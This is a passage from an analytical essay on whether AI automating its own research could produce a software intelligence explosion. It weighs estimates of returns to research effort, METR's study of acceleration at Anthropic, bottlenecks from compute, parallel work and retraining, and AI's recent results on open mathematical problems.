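Ramez Naam, whose 2014 model of AI generations ended in a ceiling, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the feedback's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If the other numbers in that model stay the same, his estimate implies that each point on the index adds about 1.5% to 3% to research effort, so AI would have raised research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points.

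That is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the lower part of the range in METR's survey. So the disagreement could come largely from how much people trust workers' reports that AI has made them more productive. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and admits he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

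Using a single value of r assumes that AI researchers are interchangeable with human ones, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, pointing out that under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. He defines AI's capability as the share of these tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency as how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough.

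If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost at once, and progress is limited by how fast people finish theirs. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, however many copies of it were running. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, and progress slows because problems keep getting harder.

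Each condition has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The slower one eventually sets the pace.

**Efficiency returns** are the usual ratio, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

**Capability returns** take more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes just under half of the growth in the time horizon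 to software and the rest to more computing power. The result is 3.45, which means that each doubling of research effort would raise the limit that human-only tasks place on research about 11-fold, when a twofold rise would be enough.

Both central estimates pass the test, efficiency only barely. To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input:

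| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out computing for experiments. The model also assumes that AI never takes over every task, and it does not separately account for an AI with better research judgement than any human.

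The capability estimate is less secure than it looks because it depends on two poorly known inputs. Tadepalli's figure for how work divides between short and long tasks comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours, while real research projects take months. No one has measured how well extra progress on some research tasks can make up for slow progress on others, so he borrows a value from models of the wider economy. The estimated capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4 if he included tasks down to one hour, or if he assumed that tasks can't make up for one another at all. With both changes, they would be about 0.5, and the condition would fail.

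Even so, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

### Why estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold

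Tadepalli combines four measurements of efficiency progress, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows the estimate of r based on each measurement alone.

| Evidence | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for better chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
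| Computing needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training, counting only innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Three of the measurements roughly agree. The fourth comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The innovations they studied made training about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But most of that gain came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without those changes, training became only 2.6 times more efficient.

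The tenfold spread arises partly because the estimates measure different things. The low figure excludes the gains in algorithms that came from growing scale. This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. If better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing, estimates of r from a period when computing grew four- or fivefold a year will be much too high.

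The low figure is probably too pessimistic, though. A company that stopped buying chips today would still have enormous data centres and could use any new algorithm that works at their present size. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were looking for them. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of existing computers, as university researchers already do, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find.

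The choice strongly affects Tadepalli's conclusion. Leaving out the fourth measurement and keeping the relative weights of the other three would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. If the fourth measurement were the right one, an explosion from software alone would be impossible with effort growing at close to its present rate.

The first measurement is closest to the quantity the model uses, because it measures the cost of running AI, but it covers only a small group of AI models over about a year and a half. Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen far faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test. Those declines also reflect cheaper chips, pricing decisions, and spending more on training so that the finished model costs less to run.

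Much of the remaining disagreement between the published estimates comes from the questions they answer.

| Estimate | What it describes | Result (above 1 means self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Returns if AI did all AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Strength of the feedback up to mid-2026 | about 0.6, and rising |
| Naam | Strength of the feedback in 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
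| Tadepalli | Returns while AI takes over more tasks | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability |

Ho and Whitfill could be right about full automation even if Naam is right about 2026. The feedback might be weak today only because AI does a small part of the research so far. If it stayed weak as AI took over most of the work, that would be stronger evidence against an explosion.

### Direct signs that progress is speeding up

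In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

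METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

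*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, this means it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain for themselves, about fourfold. Overconfidence may explain some of the gap, but progress could also rise by less than effort because researchers duplicate one another's work.

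METR found no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from this that AI might be able to drive its own improvement in less than a year. But a doubled pace at this stage is consistent with either a growing explosion or a temporary spurt, so it can't support that forecast by itself.

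Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

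METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

Companies have also published figures on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and had its own models rate how much of each one AI had taken over. According to Chan and colleagues, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in March. Claude's share of approved code had risen earlier, from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

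In May, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, but three months later people still led about three quarters of the research and development. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that could do 26% of research tasks and no others would raise research output at most about 2.2-fold, even with unlimited computing power. At 80%, the limit would be about 60-fold. Anthropic's figures aren't quite comparable with the model's, since Claude also helps people with work that it doesn't lead. But because the limit in the model rises so steeply with the share of tasks AI can do, a modest speed-up now is compatible with a much larger one later.

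Anthropic published only totals, so nobody outside the company can see which tasks AI has taken over or check the ratings. Tests also become less useful as AI gets better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Telling a stronger loop from more chips and staff

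METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, and others only for feedback that is strong enough. Almost all of the evidence above shows only that feedback exists. To show that it is strong enough, researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that has grown.

If a company hires more quickly or buys more chips, its models will improve more quickly even if AI contributes nothing, so faster progress alone doesn't show self-improvement. METR's check on training compute addresses one of these explanations, at one company.

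Heavier use of AI is also ambiguous evidence of self-improvement, because running AI takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows daily AI spending per researcher rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Companies wouldn't spend so much if the AI weren't useful. But some of the resulting speed-up comes from moving chips to a new purpose, which can't continue indefinitely because the share of compute can't rise above 100%.

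The most useful data would measure how much research improves when only the AI changes. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, without changing any team's staff or chips. If the newer model scored one point higher on the Epoch index and the teams using it got at least 15% more research done, the feedback would pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain per point was rising.

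Companies could also measure how much they gain from more AI labour of the same quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, so more copies of the same AI would have added little on that task. If newer models keep finding improvements well beyond that level of spending, the feedback is getting stronger for reasons other than extra chips.

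Randomised experiments with staff and chips are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers instead. Companies could ask them how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would help to show whether a shortage of chips or of people is holding research back.

Better data on efficiency would resolve more of the uncertainty than any of these. Companies would have to publish how much computing it took to train and run their recent models, at several sizes, to reach a fixed level of ability. That would show whether efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs.

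The clearest evidence would come from a company that stopped adding staff and chips for a year. If its models kept improving at an accelerating rate, the improvements themselves would be sustaining the acceleration. No leading company has tried this, and none has a commercial reason to.

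## Finding the research steps that more intelligence does not shorten

Thinking is only one input to AI research. Developers also need chips, experiments, people and time for training runs to finish. If AI multiplies the thinking while the other inputs stay fixed, one scarce input could hold up the whole process, even if r is well above 1.

### When AI does 90% of the work

Suppose AI can do 90% of AI research almost instantly and people have to do the other 10%. Research might then go ten times as fast or several hundred times as fast, depending on how the two parts combine.

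If a project consists of steps that have to follow one another, the steps AI can't shorten limit how much faster it can go. For example, if AI can reduce nine months of a ten-month project to almost nothing but can't shorten the last month, the project can become at most ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from running on more processors.

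Tadepalli arrives at a much higher limit, because the tasks in his model go on side by side and people move to the ones that AI can't do. If a is the share of tasks AI can do, research output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. At 0, extra work doesn't make up for the shortage at all. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, the formula gives about 366.

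The limit is higher here than in the tenfold case for two reasons. The whole staff now works on a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much attention. Abundant AI work also makes up for part of the shortage of human work. For example, a very thorough AI analysis can leave a human reviewer with less to check. This substitution raises the limit by a further factor of about 37. Without it, the limit would be ten, even if all the staff moved to those tasks.

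The table covers the range of σ that Tadepalli considers plausible.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Largest possible gain with 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold |
| 0.61 | 366-fold |
| 0.83 | about 760,000-fold |

These limits assume unlimited AI labour. At σ = 0.61, AI labour worth 100 times the human staff would raise output about 68-fold.

The right calculation depends on which step remains. A company can assign ten times as many people to review code, but the extra reviewers can't make a month-long training run finish in three days.

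### Whether research labour can replace chips

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion most often argue that computing power would limit it, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates the objection using economists' estimates from other industries. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and equipment is about 0.7. If the same were true of AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast on today's chips. Other published estimates of the maximum speed-up range from twofold to a hundredfold.

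Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, one can replace the other, but if they hardly changed the mix, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

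Their first model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which means research labour can easily replace chips. A software intelligence explosion is then possible if r is above 1.

Their second model counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though computing became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The second model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. An explosion on fixed chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, a constant human staff could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill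 and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio for OpenAI is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%.

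The first estimate has a different problem. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the result, which shouldn't have changed if raw computing were the right measure. The study does show that the result depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

### Smaller experiments, better experiments and more chips

There are good reasons to think experiments can stay small. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute (Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

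Forethought also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder shortage, because growing research staffs may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, identifies this as a crux of the debate. The retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues is discouraging here. The gains it measured mainly help large models, so a company that ran only small experiments might have missed most of them. Forethought concedes in an essay on data that this problem could block a software intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved half as fast once training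 runs stopped growing, r would also halve, so an estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7.

AI could also choose its experiments better than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research problems. An AI or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same separate AI wrote the code in every case. Each AI or expert had up to 40 hours on a single chip. To reach the same score, the best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

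The best models' advantage in chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so AI's speed in reaching good results is improving much faster than its ability to surpass them. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably favors AI.

Given these replies, Forethought puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1. If σ is 0.83, progress with a fixed supply of chips could never become more than about 30 times as fast, while if σ is 1 there is no ceiling. Forethought concludes that a shortage of chips probably won't matter much in the early stages of an explosion, which seems slightly too confident. By the same formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it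 is 1, so the shortage could slow progress by a factor of three fairly early.

The number of chips can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more chips. If computing limits research, the limit rises in proportion to the number of chips. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, a sixfold limit would become about 20-fold after one year and 65-fold after two. Progress could keep accelerating for a while, but only as fast as manufacturers could build chips and power stations could supply them with electricity. A company would also have to use the new chips for more experiments, because if it used them all for larger models, it could run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

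### Work that cannot be split among more researchers

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The Jones equation allows for some of this through λ, which measures how much parallel work speeds up research. But even if λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, and the equation sets no upper limit on that speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there must be a limit at any given time. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

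Trammell suggests that useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the effort available, and the most that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools "parallelization technology". Software that lets a team of AI agents coordinate its own work is one example. After AI takes over research, the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as quickly as research effort grows, they don't get in the way, and the usual condition on r decides the outcome.
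- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

So in Trammell's model an r above 1 is necessary for a software intelligence explosion but doesn't guarantee one.

Experiments partly limit the speed of AI research, because a training run is a long series of calculations, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, and they couldn't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

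Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. More intelligent researchers may also need fewer rounds of trial and error. But copies of today's models tend to think alike, so a thousand of them may contribute little more than ten.

Simulation can turn some sequential work into parallel work. With an accurate enough simulator, the engineers could test many changes to the factory at once. Simulation helps less in AI research because a training run is already a computation. A simulation that uses less compute is a smaller experiment, and its result may not hold for the full-size run.

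Nobody knows how high the limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### The time it takes to train a new model

Training a leading AI model takes about three months. If every new generation takes that long to train, self-improvement can't speed up indefinitely.

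Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the delay from retraining may be small. On its central estimate, AI software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model faster, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

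This assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Forethought also simulated AI suddenly taking over research when training runs still took 100 days. In one version, the modeled software level reached infinity after 16 months with retraining and after five months without it. Starting with 30-day runs shortened the version with retraining from 16 months to ten.

Forethought suggests several ways to shorten the wait for a better model. Developers can improve an existing model with better prompts, better tools or short periods of extra training. They can also use part of an efficiency gain to train faster. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Companies choose the length of their training runs partly by weighing cost against speed, and they would have a strong reason to choose shorter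 runs if models went out of date within weeks.

These remedies work only as long as developers can keep shortening the cycle. Suppose each generation of software took at least three months to develop and was at most twice as good as the last. Software could then improve no more than 16-fold a year. If the minimum were one month, it could improve up to about 4,000-fold. Either minimum would eventually limit accelerating progress to exponential growth, though growth of 4,000-fold a year would hardly be a stall.

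By contrast, progress still accelerates under a delay that lengthens every generation by the same percentage. If generations would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Forethought uses this reasoning to argue that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it. Developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human expertise, but an AI that had surpassed people would have to create better data itself. It would also have to learn to use its own inventions without the millions of human-written explanations and examples from which it learned today's methods. Forethought expects each problem to slow every generation by roughly the same percentage. The argument would fail if that percentage grew with each generation.

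### Spurts of progress and narrow acceleration

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose an AI system relies on two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI can improve only the second. The computing costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency, A, follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

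If two processes each account for half the cost at first, making the second ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, and a third adds 1%. Overall efficiency never quite doubles. The feedback loop would therefore look strong in early measurements, then fade even if AI kept improving the second process at the same rate.

A process can also have its own limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double that use.

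A company could move its people and its AI to the first process once the second required few resources. That works if AI can help with the first process at all. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Progress might then come in spurts, each lasting until another part of the research becomes the main bottleneck.

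Acceleration could also stay confined to AI research and similar work. AI might improve at an increasing rate at mathematics, coding and optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve slowly at jobs for which little data exists. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms accelerate if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the speed of further gains by more than 1%. Suppose the speed rises by 1.2%, but each 1% gain also makes further gains 0.3% less useful for the wider economy. The net effect is 0.9%, below the 1% needed for acceleration, so AI's broader abilities would improve at a falling rate while its algorithms improved at a rising one.

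### What AI researchers expect

AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. He accepts that AI is improving itself but thinks too much is lost in the process for progress to take off.

Some of the loss comes from optimizing for the wrong thing. AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model that is more accurate on paper isn't always more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

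Coordination also limits the gains from adding AI agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon enough. People will also keep control of the largest budgets, since no company is likely to let AI spend billions of dollars on experiments unsupervised. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

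Lambert is persuasive about the friction but never estimates its size, and a process can lose a lot to friction at each step and still accelerate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before also fits poorly with linear progress, although Lambert did expect 2026 to be an exceptional year. His point about budgets depends on companies choosing to keep people in charge. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicted instead that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them.

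Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing came up as a limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but some interviewees pointed out that the companies also have an incentive to impress investors. The sample was also not random, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

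Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A year later, *TasteVal* partly addressed these doubts by reporting that its best model designed experiments more efficiently than the experts. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every contestant the problem to solve, so AI could still be bad at deciding which problems are worth solving.

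### Drug trials and software releases

Outside AI research, slow steps are often easier to see. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) describes this as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A more intelligent AI might have found the drug sooner, but doctors would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs got worse.

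Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and seven to test it. If AI could find the drug in an afternoon, patients would get it after seven years instead of twelve. Simulation might eventually replace some trials, but first it would have to predict what a drug does in a human body, and much of the data for that comes from trials. For now, AI can probably help more by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail.

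A seven-year wait also doesn't limit how many drugs can be tested during it. If AI found a thousand promising drugs, doctors could test them all at the same time, given enough patients and money. Self-improvement is more sensitive to delay because each generation of AI builds the next.

In software, much of the delay comes from people. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If the steps in making software follow one another, these figures imply that coding was only about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%, unless AI also sped up the other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product.

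The gap could also exist because each release contains more improvements than before, or because programmers are using AI to write code that nobody needs. Downloads didn't rise to match the extra coding, which makes much larger or better releases a less likely explanation. Anyone who estimates the speed of AI research from the amount of code AI writes could make the same mistake.

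## Comparing the models with the open problems AI has attempted

In 2026 mathematical research suddenly became cheap, which makes mathematics the closest thing to a test of the hard-problems objection. Proving a theorem requires no patients, laboratory or training runs, so mathematics avoids most of the slow steps that hold back other fields. AI companies could try their models on a large stock of famous problems, many open for decades, and see how many they solved.

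### The most-discussed open problems

In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been settled in the previous six months. Fewer than 32 were settled from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The recent pace is therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. At the rate Bergal found for notable conjectures, mathematicians would have needed about 65 years to settle 32% of a list.

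In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. Kwa gave it as an example of a problem that far more effort might well solve.

Counting mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. Most problems that appear in thousands of papers are ones that many good mathematicians have failed to solve, so the top 100 is certainly not a list of easy problems. But AI companies have the most to gain from solving famous problems and probably use the most computing power on them. The 32% may therefore overstate how far cheap research would advance an ordinary open problem.

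A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching through many candidates, without any deep argument. In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports nearly the same share as djbinder's for AI, 78 out of 372, in a much larger set of results that OpenAI published in October. Both counts are evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

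### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

The October release is more useful because OpenAI did report how many problems it tried. It gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers with results on 372 of the problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

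- The model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems.
- It fully solved about 234 of them, or 5.9%.
- About 91% yielded nothing that OpenAI published, and about 94% were still open in their full form.

The prediction that cheap research would leave most hard problems unsolved was right about this list. But the attempts were very cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

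If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent at most about $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or $17,000 for each full solution. The failures may have cost more, since the three-hour average covers only the successes. Even at several times that price, a full solution would cost far less than paying a mathematician to spend a career on one of these problems.

The 9% also depends on this particular list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI's answers to ten research problems for the First Proof project. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems. By August, AI had solved only three of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's list, mostly the less interesting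 ones.

These rates run from 6% to 70%. Differences between the AI systems explain some of the spread, but much of it must come from how people chose the problems. A company could raise its success rate tenfold by picking easier problems, without changing its AI.

### What the models of difficulty would have predicted

Under logarithmic returns, the share of problems solved depends on the factor by which total effort on each problem has grown. Nobody knows how much ordinary research three hours of AI thinking replaces, so nobody could have used the models to predict the 5.9%. But we can use the models to work backwards from that share and find how much the effort must have grown.

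The table does this for four versions of the earlier models, assuming that every problem got the same amount of computing. It then shows the share each version predicts if OpenAI repeated the exercise with 10 or 100 times as much computing. The last two rows are extreme cases for comparison.

| Assumption about difficulty | Growth in effort that fits 5.9% | Solved with 10 times the computing | Solved with 100 times |
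|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude | 5-fold | 13% | 22% |
| Spread evenly over 4 orders of magnitude | 1.7-fold | 23% | 47% |
| Each doubling of effort solves 10% of what is left | 1.5-fold | 24% | 45% |
| Each doubling of effort solves 1% of what is left | 64-fold | 9% | 12% |
| Every three-hour attempt has the same chance on every problem | not needed | 45% | almost all |
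| AI can solve 5.9% of the problems and never the rest | not needed | 5.9% | 5.9% |

All the rows fit the October release equally well, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Their predictions for 100 times as much computing power range from no further progress to solving almost every problem on the list.

The second column gives some reason to doubt the most pessimistic versions of logarithmic returns. Suppose people had already spent 50 researcher-years on a typical problem. For the 12-order version to be right, three hours of computing must have added the equivalent of about 200 more researcher-years. The figure is about 3,200 for the version with 1% per doubling, and only about 36 and 24 for the other two. If the typical problem was obscure and people had spent only one researcher-year on it, the figure for the 12-order version falls to four, which is easier to believe.

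Neglect can't explain the result for famous problems. Under the 12-order version, total effort on each problem would have had to grow about 7,000-fold in six months to settle 32% of the top 100. If mathematicians had spent 1,000 researcher-years on one of them, AI would have had to add about seven million. The version with four orders of magnitude requires a 19-fold increase, and the version with 10% per doubling requires a 13-fold increase.

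So either the difficulty of famous mathematical problems spans far fewer than 12 orders of magnitude, or AI's work isn't simply more of the work people were already doing. The second explanation would undermine all four versions, because each gives a problem the same difficulty for people and AI.

### Whether the problems that defeated people are hard for AI

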